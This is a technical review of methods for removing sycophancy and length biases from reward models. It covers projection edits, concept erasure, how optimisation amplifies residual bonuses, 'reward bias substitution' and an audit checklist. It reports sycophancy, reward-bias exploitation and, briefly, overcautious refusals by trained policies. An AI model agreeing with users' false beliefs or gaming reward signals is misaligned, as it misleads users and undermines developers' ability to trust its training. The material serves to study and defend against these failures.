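Some loss of helpful agreement would occur even with a perfect edit. Suppose a question has two candidate answers, and the correct one scores m points more than the wrong one when the user suggests nothing. The reward model adds a bonus of b points to whichever answer the user suggests. The correct answer's margin is then:

user right: m + b

user wrong: m − b

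With b = 1.75, removing the bonus changes these two rankings:

| m | The user suggests | Margin with the bonus | Margin without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | The wrong answer | −0.5 | 1.25 |
| −0.3 | The correct answer | 1.45 | −0.3 |

The edit fixes the ranking of the first question but breaks that of the second, which the reward model had ranked correctly only because of the user's suggestion. In general, removing the bonus fixes the ranking of questions with m between 0 and 1.75 when the user is wrong, and breaks it for questions with m between −1.75 and 0 when the user is right. A perfect edit would bring both rates in the table of results down to zero, because the user's suggestion would no longer affect the ranking.

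The net effect depends on how often the reward model and the user are right. Suppose Skywork-Qwen-8B ranks 80% of questions correctly by itself, and users are right half the time. The edit then gains at most 0.8 × 0.5 × 7.5 = 3.0 percentage points of accuracy from resisting wrong suggestions, and loses 0.2 × 0.5 × 18 = 1.8 points from rejecting correct ones. The same calculation for AllenAI-Llama-8B gives a gain of at most 0.7 points and a loss of 5.4. These figures exclude questions on which the reward model and the user are both right or both wrong, though the edit may change those rankings too.

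A bonus of zero for agreeing with the user isn't always the right target either. If raters always choose the correct answer, the score difference in the Bradley-Terry model is the log-odds that an answer is correct. A suggestion from users who are right with probability q should then shift the margin by ln(q / (1 − q)), provided their mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's. A bonus of 1.75 would suit users who are right about 85% of the time, but users who are right 60% of the time would justify a bonus of only about 0.4. A developer might still prefer zero, since people who ask for a check on their own answer gain little from a score that partly reflects that answer.

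The mathematics result for AllenAI-Llama-8B doesn't fit this account. Lowering b should make the model accept both wrong and correct suggestions less often, and raising it should make the model accept both more often. After the edit, the model accepted wrong suggestions more often, but its acceptance of correct ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. The edit must have changed something besides the bonus, most likely the reward for correctness.

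### When agreement overlaps with correctness

A projection can weaken the reward for correctness if the activations represent correctness and agreement in overlapping directions. Let u be the direction for correctness and p the direction for agreement, both of length 1, with a cosine of 0.6 between them. A response with correctness c and agreement a has the activation h, and the reward head is w:

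h = c·u + a·p

w = u + 0.4p

score before the edit = w · h = (1 + 0.4 × 0.6)c + (0.6 + 0.4)a = 1.24c + a

Projecting out p removes the agreement term and also the part of u that lies along p:

h_null = c(u − 0.6p)

score after the edit = w · h_null = 0.64c

The edit removes the bonus for agreement, but also almost half of the reward for correctness. If these were the only two features, the rankings would now be perfect. But suppose a polished tone adds 0.8 points through a third direction, at right angles to both. If neither answer agrees with the user, a plain correct answer beat a polished wrong one by 1.24 − 0.8 = 0.44 points before the edit, and loses to it by 0.16 points afterward.

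#### What goes into the probe

The example assumes that the probe finds p exactly, but a difference-of-means probe also picks up any other difference between its two groups. If every suggestion in its examples is wrong and the alternative is always the correct answer, the agreeing responses are also the incorrect ones, and the probe points along p − u. If every suggestion is right and the alternative is wrong, it points along p + u. With the same h and w as before, full projection gives:

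| Suggestions in the probe's examples | Probe direction | Score after projection |
|---|---|---|
| Half right, half wrong | p | 0.64c |
| All wrong | p − u | 1.12c + 1.12a |
| All right | p + u | 0.12c − 0.12a |

In the second row, the edit increases the bonus for agreement from 1 to 1.12. A correction scored 0.24 points higher than a wrong answer that agreed with the user before the edit, but the two tie afterward. In the third row, correctness hardly affects the score after the edit. Fein and colleagues' template does not specify whether the suggested answer is right, so an uneven mix of right and wrong suggestions is one possible reason for the AllenAI result. Rebuilding the probe with equal numbers of each would test this.

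The wording of a prompt can also affect the probe. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) examines a difference-of-means direction in a language model that writes answers. The model agreed sycophantically on 93% of prompts with a casual tone, 5% of neutral prompts and 2% of prompts that addressed it as an expert would. The direction came from the casual prompts. Steering with it reduced correct agreement about hard facts by 3% on those prompts but by 30% on the neutral ones, where there was little sycophancy to remove. Developers should therefore measure both the benefit and the harm of an edit on prompts worded differently from the examples used to build the probe.

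#### Evidence from repeated projection

Fein and colleagues also looked for evidence that did not depend on whether their edit had worked. They took the linear classifiers mentioned earlier, projected out the direction each one used, then trained another on what was left. If the second classifier can only guess, with an AUC near 0.5, one direction contained all the information that a linear classifier could use. The table shows both AUCs for length and for sycophancy, where the task was to tell agreement with a wrong suggestion from agreement with a right one:

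| Reward model | Length, first | Length, second | Sycophancy, first | Sycophancy, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.837 | 0.608 | 0.491 | 0.534 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.996 | 0.509 | 0.606 | 0.378 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.999 | 0.587 | 0.613 | 0.489 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 1.000 | 0.655 | 0.771 | 0.455 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.000 | 0.770 | 0.566 | 0.511 |

The researchers conclude that the two kinds of agreement share a direction, which would explain why removing one also removes the other. However, the length classifiers separated long answers from short ones, while the sycophancy columns don't report the equivalent test, which would separate agreement from disagreement. The results support the claim that a linear edit at the final layer can't single out agreement with wrong suggestions, but they don't show whether agreement as a whole takes up one direction or several.

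The evidence is weaker than it looks for two other reasons. The classifiers pool many questions, so differences in subject matter could hide a consistent difference between the two kinds of agreement within each question. Style, the other high-complexity bias, also behaved much like a low-complexity one in this test. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, removing a single direction lowered the AUC for style from 0.850 to 0.534.

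In language models that write answers, the overlap between the directions for agreeing with a user's false claims and agreeing with true ones depends on the layer. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in early layers and below 0.2 in middle layers. The direction for praise was nearly at right angles to both in all layers.

This suggests editing a reward model at a middle layer, where agreement with true claims and agreement with false claims may be easier to separate. The model doesn't need a separate mechanism for each, because one direction for agreement, p, and another for correctness, u, could produce the same pattern. If each kind of agreement is measured by comparing agreeing with disagreeing, agreement with true claims points along p + u and agreement with false claims along p − u. These are at right angles whenever p and u have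 equal length. In early layers, before the model distinguishes true claims from false ones, both would be p.

### What linear erasure guarantees

Research on concept erasure describes more exactly what such an edit can achieve. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a method that changes the activations so that no linear classifier can predict a concept from them better than a constant guess would. For a yes-or-no concept such as agreement, this means giving examples with and without the concept the same average activation. As *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) explains, LEACE does this with the smallest average squared change of any edit of its kind. It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, then removes at most one direction. The reward-head edits in *BiasReducer* are closely related but skip the rescaling.

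When the developer knows whether each response agrees with the user, a more precise version is available. With X as the activation and Z as 1 for agreement and 0 otherwise, it is:

X′ = X − (difference between the group averages) × (Z − average of Z)

This moves every response in a group by the same amount until the two groups' averages meet. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the agreeing responses (4, 5) and (6, 7) become (2.5, 3) and (4.5, 5), while the disagreeing ones become (2.5, 4) and (4.5, 4). With the reward head (1, 0), the average bonus for agreement falls from 3 to zero, as it did with projection. But the rewards for the two agreeing responses stay 2 points apart, whereas projection left them only 0.32 apart. The method requires a person or another model to label every response by group before the reward model scores it.

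Neither version protects the reward for correctness when correct answers agree with the user more often than wrong ones do. A variant called SPLINCE addresses this by also preserving the covariance between the activations and a task label. In the example with overlapping directions, the task label would be correctness, and the developer would want a score of 1.24c after the edit instead of 0.64c. SPLINCE therefore requires examples with known answers, which are easy to find in mathematics but hard to find for personal advice.

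#### Equal averages and unequal rankings

Guaranteeing that two groups of responses have the same average score does not guarantee that they rank equally, and best-of-N selection uses rankings. Suppose four agreeing responses score 1, 1, 1 and −3, and four disagreeing ones all score 0. Both groups average zero, but an agreeing response outscores a disagreeing one in 75% of comparisons. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the same point about AUC, another measure of ranking. After an edit, a tester should report win rates as well as the average score gap.

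An average bias of zero can also hide opposite biases in different subjects. Suppose agreement shifts the activation by (2, 0) in mathematics and by (0, 2) in general knowledge, and the reward head is (1, 0.2). The bonus for agreement is 2 points in mathematics and 0.4 in general knowledge. With equal numbers of examples from each subject, the probe points along (1, 1), and projecting this direction out of the reward head changes the head to (0.4, −0.4). The bonus is now 0.8 points in mathematics and −0.8 in general knowledge. The average is zero, but the reward model still favors agreement in mathematics and now penalizes it in general knowledge.

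If a reward model represents agreement along different directions in two subjects, projecting out one direction can leave bias in the other subject, even though the reward head is linear. A tester can check for this by building a probe for each subject, comparing the probes' directions and reporting the remaining bias by subject. Removing all of the directions would correct both subjects, but each extra direction may overlap with correctness, and removing it would then further weaken the reward for correct answers.

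#### Information that a linear test misses

The guarantee also doesn't extend to nonlinear classifiers. Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) is the best-known demonstration. It examined two methods for debiasing word embeddings, which had made words such as "nurse" look neutral along the gender direction. Words with the same stereotype still clustered together, and a classifier could still recover the stereotype from the embeddings.

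The danger for a reward model depends on which layer the developer edits. If it is the final layer, the linear reward head is the only later step, so information that only a nonlinear classifier can read doesn't affect the score. If it is an earlier layer, the remaining nonlinear layers may recover the feature from what is left. Further training could also make the score depend on the feature again. The developer can use a nonlinear classifier to check whether the information survives, and repeat the counterfactual test on the final scores to check whether it still affects them.

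### When the preference data are the problem

A bias is hard to remove without harming the rest of the score. It can also be hard to tell which part of the score comes from the bias, because preference data don't record why a response won.

Suppose users are right in every training example, so the correct response is always the one that agrees with them. Three reward models then make identical predictions:

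| Reward model | Lead of the correct response, user right | Lead of the correct response, user wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards correctness: 2c | 2 | 2 |
| Rewards both: c + a | 2 | 0 |
| Rewards agreement: 2a | 2 | −2 |

If the user is right in every comparison, no amount of data can distinguish a reward model that rewards correctness from one that rewards agreement. In practice some users are wrong, but perhaps not often enough to matter. If 2% of the comparisons involve a wrong user and raters always choose the correction, the average training penalty is 0.127 for the model that rewards correctness and 0.167 for the model that rewards agreement. That difference of 0.04 is a weak incentive to learn correctness, which is much harder to detect than agreement. If raters choose the correction in only half of those comparisons, both models have the same penalty and the incentive disappears.

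A developer can check whether the training data separate correctness from agreement with the user by counting the comparisons in which the two favour different responses. If there are few, adding more addresses the cause more directly than editing the model's activations. The developer can also retrain the same reward model several times from different random starting points. If the runs perform equally well on ordinary data but differ widely when users are wrong, the data have not determined what the model should reward.

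Raters who prefer agreement create a different problem, because the reward model then learns to predict ratings that include a bonus for agreement. Gaebler and colleagues treat this as label bias, a systematic difference between the recorded labels and what the developer wants to predict. They cite earlier research which found that a feature can improve predictions of the labels while worsening predictions of the real target.

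To check whether the labels cause the bias, a tester can take questions with known answers and compare the raters' choices with the answer key, separately for users who are right and users who are wrong. If the raters often prefer answers that agree with wrong users, the labels need correcting. If they rarely do but the reward model often scores such answers higher, the bias has another cause, such as the shortcut just described.

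### Why other studies report success

Several studies have reduced sycophancy with methods that look similar to the one that failed here. The reward-head edits in *BiasReducer* lowered judged sycophancy in two policies, and penalties based on a probe or a named criterion have also worked. The results could differ because the studies defined sycophancy differently, tested for it differently or used different methods.

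*BiasReducer* edits the reward head with the same operation as null-space projection but chooses a different direction, so the method can't explain much of the difference. Its definition of sycophancy differs more. *BiasReducer* identifies sycophancy partly through an automatic measurement of the response's text, which can't check whether the user is right, so the edit may mainly target deferential language.

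The judge also used a single label for flattery and false agreement. In *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), most of the sycophantic praise exaggerated the quality of the user's work. An edit that removed such compliments would lower the judged rate of sycophancy, even if the policy still accepted every wrong answer.

The tests also differ in what they count as a failure. In tests by Fein and colleagues on BigBench, projection cut how often Skywork-Qwen-8B sided with wrong suggestions by more than half. That result alone would have made projection look like a success, but they also tested correct suggestions, which revealed the drawback. The policy experiments in *BiasReducer* did not test correct suggestions. Results for *BiasReducer*'s sycophancy edit alone were also mixed. Accuracy on JudgeBiasBench, which includes sycophancy among its seven categories, changed by between −1.4 and +6.6 points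 across five reward models.

A study of language models shows how much the choice of test matters. O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, used a probe and a sparse autoencoder to find the roughly 3% of neurons most closely associated with sycophancy, then fine-tuned only those. The table shows how often two Gemma models chose the answer that matched the user's stated views:

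| Questions about | Gemma-2-2B, before | After | Gemma-2-9B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing research | 91.3% | 50.0% | 98.6% | 83.4% |
| Philosophy | 90.4% | 50.2% | 98.7% | 60.8% |
| Politics | 50.2% | 79.6% | 74.2% | 86.1% |

Sycophancy fell in two subjects but rose in the third, politics, which the researchers' summary lists among the improvements. The 50% results are also ambiguous, because a model would score about 50% if it ignored the user's views or if it had lost the ability to answer and was guessing.

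Only the criteria-based reward of Gaebler and colleagues uses a clearly different method. Its sycophancy criterion checks how the response would change without the user's opinion, so it can avoid penalizing honest agreement in a way that a fixed direction for agreement can't.

One test for sycophancy measures how much higher a policy rates a text when the user likes it than when the user dislikes it. This detects overcorrection better than counting sycophantic responses does, because a policy that had learned to contradict everyone would have a negative score. But a policy could give the same wrong rating both times and score perfectly. The test also doesn't measure whether the policy adopts a user's wrong answer to a factual question.

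Projecting out a general direction for agreement reduces good and bad agreement together, while the reported successes mostly measured flattery, wording or the influence of opinions. The evidence therefore doesn't show that sycophancy as a whole resists linear correction. A direct comparison would apply projection, a reward-head edit, a probe penalty and a sycophancy criterion to the same reward model. It would use questions with known answers, pair each with right and wrong suggestions, and report the change in accuracy for each combination of a right or wrong user with a right or wrong reward model.

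## How optimisation exploits the bias that remains

When a correction leaves part of a bias in the reward model, the effect on the policy depends on how strongly training optimises the score. Even a small bonus for agreement can make occasional sycophancy common. Optimisation can also change behaviours that the correction never targeted, and a test on a fixed set of responses may not reveal these changes.

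### How a small bonus grows

With the usual penalty for straying from the reference policy, the best possible policy has an exact formula, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use as their starting point:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here, π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the reference policy gives response y to prompt x, and β is the weight of the penalty, so a smaller β means stronger optimisation. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

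Suppose the reference policy agrees with a user's mistake in 20% of its responses. The reward model gives those responses a bonus of 0.2 points and otherwise scores everything equally. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the weight of each agreeing response by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4. The new share of agreeing responses is 0.2 × 7.4 / (0.2 × 7.4 + 0.8), or 65%. The table shows what happens as a correction shrinks the bonus:

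| Remaining bonus | Agreement with β = 0.1 | Agreement with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 65% | 93% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 29% | 40% |
| 0.03 | 25% | 31% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |

With β = 0.1, halving the bonus still leaves agreement at 40%, twice the starting rate. Reducing it to 25% requires removing about 85% of the bonus. If the developer halves the bonus and later halves β as well, agreement returns to 65%, because the bonus and β affect agreement only through their ratio. Real training only approximates this formula, and real responses differ in much more than agreement, so these percentages are only illustrative.

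### When training increases sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues derive the exact condition under which optimisation increases agreement with a user's false belief. If p is the reference policy's rate of agreement, then in the notation used here:

change in agreement = p(1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct) / Z

M_agree is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing responses, M_correct is the average over the correcting responses, and Z is the average over all responses. In the example, these averages are 7.4, 1 and 2.28, so agreement rises by 0.16 × 6.4 / 2.28, or 45 percentage points.

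Because of the factor p(1 − p), optimisation has little to amplify when a policy rarely agrees with mistakes. If the reference policy agreed 1% of the time instead of 20%, the same bonus would raise agreement only to about 7%.

The exponential gives the highest scores most of the weight, so optimisation can increase agreement even when agreeing responses score lower on average. Suppose 20% of responses agree with the user before optimisation. Corrections all score 0, nine in ten agreeing responses score −0.1, and the tenth scores 0.5, so agreeing responses average −0.04. With β = 1, agreement falls slightly, to 19.7%. With β = 0.1, optimisation is stronger and agreement rises to 79%, because training concentrates on the few agreeing responses that score highest. The average score gap reliably predicts whether agreement rises or falls only when optimisation is weak.

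Best-of-N selection also depends on the highest-scoring responses, but it uses only their ranking. In the first example, the selected response agrees with the user whenever at least one of the N samples does, which happens 59% of the time with 4 samples and 97% with 16. Halving the bonus would change nothing here, since agreeing responses would still rank first. In practice, other differences between responses can outweigh a small bonus, so the bias's effect depends on the size of the bonus relative to the usual spread of scores.

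Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the previous answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions.

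They then applied best-of-N selection to responses from an ordinary instruction-tuned policy. As N grew, agreement rose on the questions where the reward model had scored endorsement higher than correction, and fell on those where it had scored correction higher. The score gaps came from another model's responses, so the prediction held across models. A reward model can therefore reduce sycophancy on most questions while increasing it on a large minority, which an overall average would hide.

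#### The smallest penalty that stops the increase

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. It subtracts a penalty λ from every response that agrees with a false belief:

λ = β × ln(M_agree / M_correct), or 0 if this is negative

In the first example, λ is 0.1 × ln 7.4 = 0.2, which exactly cancels the bonus. In the example with a few very high scores, λ is 0.27, even though agreeing responses score lower on average.

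This penalty produces the policy closest to the one ordinary training would have produced, among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference policy. The proof idea is that the penalty lowers the reward of every agreeing response by the same amount, so relative probabilities stay the same within the agreeing group and within the correcting group. Only the split between the groups changes, by just enough to meet the limit.

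The guarantee is modest, because a policy that starts at 20% agreement stays at 20%. The penalty depends on β, so developers have to recalculate it whenever they change the strength of optimisation. Applying it requires a detector that can identify when a response agrees with a user who is wrong, and a policy trained against such a detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation. A single λ for all prompts is more practical, but it limits agreement only on average.

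Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training. Papadatos and Freedman tested a probe penalty with a similar form, and it reduced sycophancy. Nobody has compared the two to see whether the smaller adjustment preserves more of the benefits of training.

### How correcting one feature can change another

Features of a policy's responses tend to occur together, so changing the reward for one can change others. Lamparth and colleagues study a failure they call reward bias substitution, in which a correction suppresses one bias and optimisation shifts towards another.

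They begin with a list of features and a regression that predicts the reward model's scores on the audit distribution, the fixed set of prompts and responses used for testing. For example:

r ≈ g₁ × length + g₂ × confidence + g₃ × sycophancy

Each g is the reward model's linear reliance on that feature. A single-feature correction subtracts one of the terms:

corrected r = r − g₁ × length

Repeating the regression on the same data now gives a reliance on length of exactly zero and leaves the other values unchanged. The correction will therefore always pass this test for the bias it targets, but the optimised policy will write different responses, in which the features may be related to each other differently.

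Suppose the reference policy's longer responses tend to sound less confident, with a correlation of −0.4, and the reward model gives 0.5 points for each standard deviation of length. If the features follow a normal distribution, removing the length term has this effect on the optimised policy:

change in average confidence = −(correlation × g₁) / β

With β = 1, confidence rises by 0.2 standard deviations. The reward for length had favoured longer, more hedged responses, and the correction removed that effect. The formula doesn't contain g₂, so confidence would rise by the same amount even if the reward model didn't reward it. A shift in another feature therefore doesn't prove that the policy has started to exploit a second bias.

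#### The possible outcomes

To classify a correction, Lamparth and colleagues compare the policy optimised with the original reward to the policy optimised with the corrected one. They look at the change in true quality and at the other features on the list that should have no effect on the score:

| True quality | Other unjustified features stay the same | At least one changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Success | Contaminated success |
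| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

Overcorrection can have two causes. The correction may be too strong, in which case a weaker version would improve quality. The feature may also carry useful information, so that correcting for it doesn't improve quality at any strength. Measuring quality at several partial strengths shows which is the cause.

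Whether a correction helps or harms the policy can also depend on the audit data used to estimate it. In one simulation, the reward was a curved function of length, so its slope differed between short and long responses. When the audit responses were of average length, the estimated reliance on length was 1.0, and subtracting it made the policy worse. When they were mostly short, the estimate was −1.4, and subtracting it made the policy better. The reward model, reference policy and β were the same in both cases.

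### Why fixed test responses are not enough

The paper's first theorem is that four situations exist in which every possible score on the audit data is identical, but the correction has a different outcome in each: success, contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection. Knowing the true quality of every audit response would not help to distinguish them.

The proof constructs the four situations. Each response has three features, which can be thought of as length, confidence and quality. The reward model adds all three together, although only quality matters, and the correction removes length. In the audit data, the features are uncorrelated. The four situations differ only in the reference policy, whose responses have different correlations between length and the other features. With β = 1, the results are:

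| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

In the first row, for example, removing the reward for length improves quality because the reference policy's longer responses are worse. The same correction lowers quality in the last row, where its longer responses are better.

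The paper defines substitution broadly enough to count a change in either direction. In the table's harmful case, confidence falls, so the policy exploits that bias less than before. A length correction that happened to make a policy less sycophantic would also count as substitution. Anyone using these categories should therefore report which way each feature moved.

The linear reward and normal distributions simplify the calculation. The essential assumption is that the audit responses do not come from the reference policy. If they do, and the developer knows β, weighting each response by exp(r/β) estimates how the optimised policy will behave. The estimate is poor when optimisation favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces, because the sample will contain few of them.

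A theorem of this kind proves that such cases exist but not that they are common. In practice, benchmark scores give some indication of how well the resulting policies perform. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. The rank correlation between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the success of policies optimised with it was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced policies of noticeably different quality.

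Ranking accuracy also doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score preserves all the rankings but has the same effect on training as halving β. In the opening example, this would raise agreement from 40% to 65%.

#### What would be enough

The second theorem states that a tester can determine the outcome from the average true quality and the average of every unjustified feature under each of the two optimised policies. The proof is short because these averages define the outcomes.

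The theorem's assumptions are hard to meet. The tester needs a measure of true quality and a complete list of unjustified features, without duplicates. With a finite sample, the tester also has to treat changes within the margin of error as zero. The test misses shifts in unlisted features and any change that leaves the average the same, such as opposite shifts in two subjects. The theorem still supports optimising a policy against the corrected reward and measuring more than the targeted feature, a recommendation the paper develops into a reporting checklist.

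### A length penalty in training

Lamparth and colleagues looked for substitution in a real training run. The policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open language model, and the reward model was Skywork-Llama-8B. They used GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt, and subtracted a length penalty from the reward:

reward = r − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

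They trained four policies at each of three penalty strengths, for 600 steps each. To measure stated confidence, they asked each policy to answer trivia questions from TriviaQA and give the probability that its answer was correct. The table shows the averages:

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
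| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The strongest penalty made responses shorter, as intended, but it also made the policy less accurate on open-ended questions and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty caused neither problem, so the penalty must be responsible. Multiple-choice accuracy did not fall, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have concluded that the correction had worked.

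Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution, with confidence replacing length. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points, but 15 of those 19 points came from lower accuracy. The experiment doesn't show that the rise in confidence caused the fall in accuracy. The researchers also didn't test whether the policy refused to answer more often, which could have lowered accuracy too, but they think this is unlikely.

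The researchers' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to score lower. This fits Fein and colleagues' finding that reward models penalised hedged correct answers. The researchers suggest a more direct check, comparing equally long responses to the same prompt to see whether the reward model scores confident ones higher, but they did not carry it out.

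The strength of the penalty also matters. Ordinary training had lengthened responses by only 12 tokens. The moderate penalty, λ = 4, brought them back to about their original length, and the accompanying changes in confidence and accuracy were of borderline statistical significance. The clear damage came at λ = 8, which made responses much shorter than before training. The researchers chose these values in advance instead of estimating the reward model's bias, so the result is better evidence about excessive penalties than about penalties fitted to a measured bias. Even at λ = 8, the average accuracy is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%.

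Sycophancy did not change significantly. The researchers suggest that it was already too high to rise much, but a rate of about 60% could still have risen substantially. The intervals extend about 6 points either way, so the test could have missed a small effect. The test also measured only whether the policy abandoned a correct answer when challenged, not whether it flattered users or endorsed their conduct.

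These results come from one small policy, one reward model, one set of training prompts and responses of at most 256 tokens. An earlier experiment by Miao and colleagues provides some support, using the same kind of length penalty on three other language models with a different reward model. Lamparth and colleagues report that the quality of the penalised policy still declined late in training, and that its responses became overcautious refusals. That evidence is only qualitative and lacks a comparison with an unpenalised policy.

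The training runs with *BiasReducer* had a more favourable result. The edited reward model shortened average responses from 331 to 285 words for Qwen and from 318 to 291 for Llama, and reduced judged sycophancy. However, the researchers did not report stated confidence or factual accuracy.

### Length and sycophancy

A length correction can affect sycophancy only if length and sycophancy are related in the responses a policy might write. To check whether they are, Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where the community had judged the poster to be at fault, so a response that endorsed the poster was probably sycophantic.

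A language-model judge labelled 38.7% of the responses as endorsing the author. After controlling for the model and the post, these responses were on average 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0). They may be shorter because approval, unlike criticism, needs no explanation, but the analysis can't establish the cause.

The difference is roughly 30 tokens, at about four characters per token. The strongest penalty in the training experiment would therefore have given a typical endorsing response an advantage of about 2.5 points over a critical one. The experiment did not test for this kind of endorsement, so it could not have detected the effect.

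The association depends on how sycophancy is measured. The same models also gave a separate one-word verdict on each post. Sorting the responses by this verdict instead gave a difference of only 15 characters, which could be chance. The two measures agreed on 72.1% of responses.

Other research has found that sycophancy and response length can move in opposite directions or rise together. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training language models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and their responses shorter. They also cite Beigi and colleagues, who found that a policy trained to exploit either sycophancy or a preference for wordiness became both more sycophantic and wordier. A length penalty might therefore increase sycophancy in one setting and reduce it in another, so developers have to measure its effect on their own policy.

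These findings all concern changes to length, warmth or the exploitation of a bias. Lamparth and colleagues did not run the opposite experiment, in which a developer corrects a reward model for sycophancy and then checks whether the policy's responses become longer, more confident or less accurate. That experiment would be more relevant to the main problem here.

### Published corrections under selection

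The researchers also tested two length corrections, Huang and colleagues' fitted curve and Fein and colleagues' projection, by having a reward model choose the best of 64 responses. As noted earlier, the curve did not, on average, reduce the correlation between length and score among responses to the same prompt. The table shows this correlation for each reward model before and after applying the curve. It also includes mathematics problems and the results of selection. A win rate below 50% means that, after adjusting for length, a judge preferred the original reward model's choices more often.

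| Reward model | Correlation, general prompts | Correlation, mathematics | Win rate, general prompts | Accuracy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 0.297 → 0.015 | 50.4% | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 0.030 → 0.146 | 48.7% | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 0.022 → 0.112 | 50.1% | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | −0.005 → 0.134 | 48.2% | 71.9% → 71.3% |
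| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | −0.024 → 0.074 | 51.2% | 65.8% → 66.2% |

After the correction, the four newer reward models favoured shorter responses to general prompts and longer solutions to mathematics problems. Both errors could arise because the curve pools different prompts. This would happen if longer answers score higher across general prompts but lower across mathematics problems, where harder problems need longer solutions.

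The effects on selection were mostly small. The clearest loss was for AllenAI-Llama-8B, whose accuracy in mathematics fell by 3.6 points. The projection had one loss on general prompts, a win rate of 46.2% for the same model, which was larger than any of the curve's losses. The researchers did not tune the curve for each reward model, and all the responses came from a single small policy. They also measured no features other than length, so they can't tell whether the losses were due to overcorrection or substitution.

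### What published studies report

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published methods for reducing biases learned from preference data. None of the papers reported enough to show that its method met the second theorem's standard for success. Five of the methods lowered true quality in at least one setting, including the curve and the projection in the tests just described. Another 12 improved the quality of an optimised policy, but their papers did not report how a stated list of other features changed. The papers on the remaining 13 did not measure the effect on a policy's true quality.

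These numbers describe what researchers measured, so they don't show that most of the methods cause substitution. The standard is also hard to meet, because it requires listing every feature that might shift, and a critic can always propose another. But some obvious measurements are missing, which is harder to excuse. For example, none of the 30 papers measured the optimised policy's confidence, even though many of the methods target length and a length correction could plausibly affect confidence.

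## Auditing a reward model and reporting what remains

An audit has to decide whether a particular reward model is fit for a particular use. Since a correction can pass every test on fixed responses and still make the policy worse, the audit has to include at least one policy optimised against the corrected model. The developer needs to set limits before seeing any results, because disappointing results are easy to excuse afterwards.

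### The audit, step by step

1. Fix the version and its use. Record the reward model's weights, its prompt template, any edits to its activations or reward head, and every other reward signal that training will combine with it. Record how strongly the developer will optimise the score, as N or β. Stop if training will use anything other than what the auditor tested.
2. Declare the features, the unbiased target for each one and the largest acceptable departure from it. Stop if nobody can state a target for a feature that matters to the use, because no result could then count as a failure.
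3. Test the known biases with counterfactual pairs and with questions that have known answers. Stop if any bias exceeds its limit, and correct it before going on.
4. Search for biases that nobody has listed, and plant a few to check the search. Stop if the search confirms a harmful bias on unseen prompts. If it misses the planted ones, record unlisted biases as untested.
5. After any correction, repeat the tests with new questions and new wording. Stop if the improvement disappears, if the bias has reversed, or if ordinary accuracy has fallen past its limit.
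6. Optimise at least two reference policies from different model families against the corrected reward, with best-of-N selection or a short training run. Measure length, stated confidence, sycophancy and correctness. Stop if either policy becomes less correct, or agrees with more mistakes, than the limits allow.

A result should pass only if the worse end of its 95% confidence interval is within the limit. Suppose a reward model is allowed to side with a wrong suggestion at most 15% of the time. If it does so on 11 of 100 questions, the Wilson interval is 6% to 19%, so the result fails. If it does so on 110 of 1,000, the interval is 9% to 13%, so the result passes. Without this rule, a developer could make an audit easier to pass by using fewer questions.

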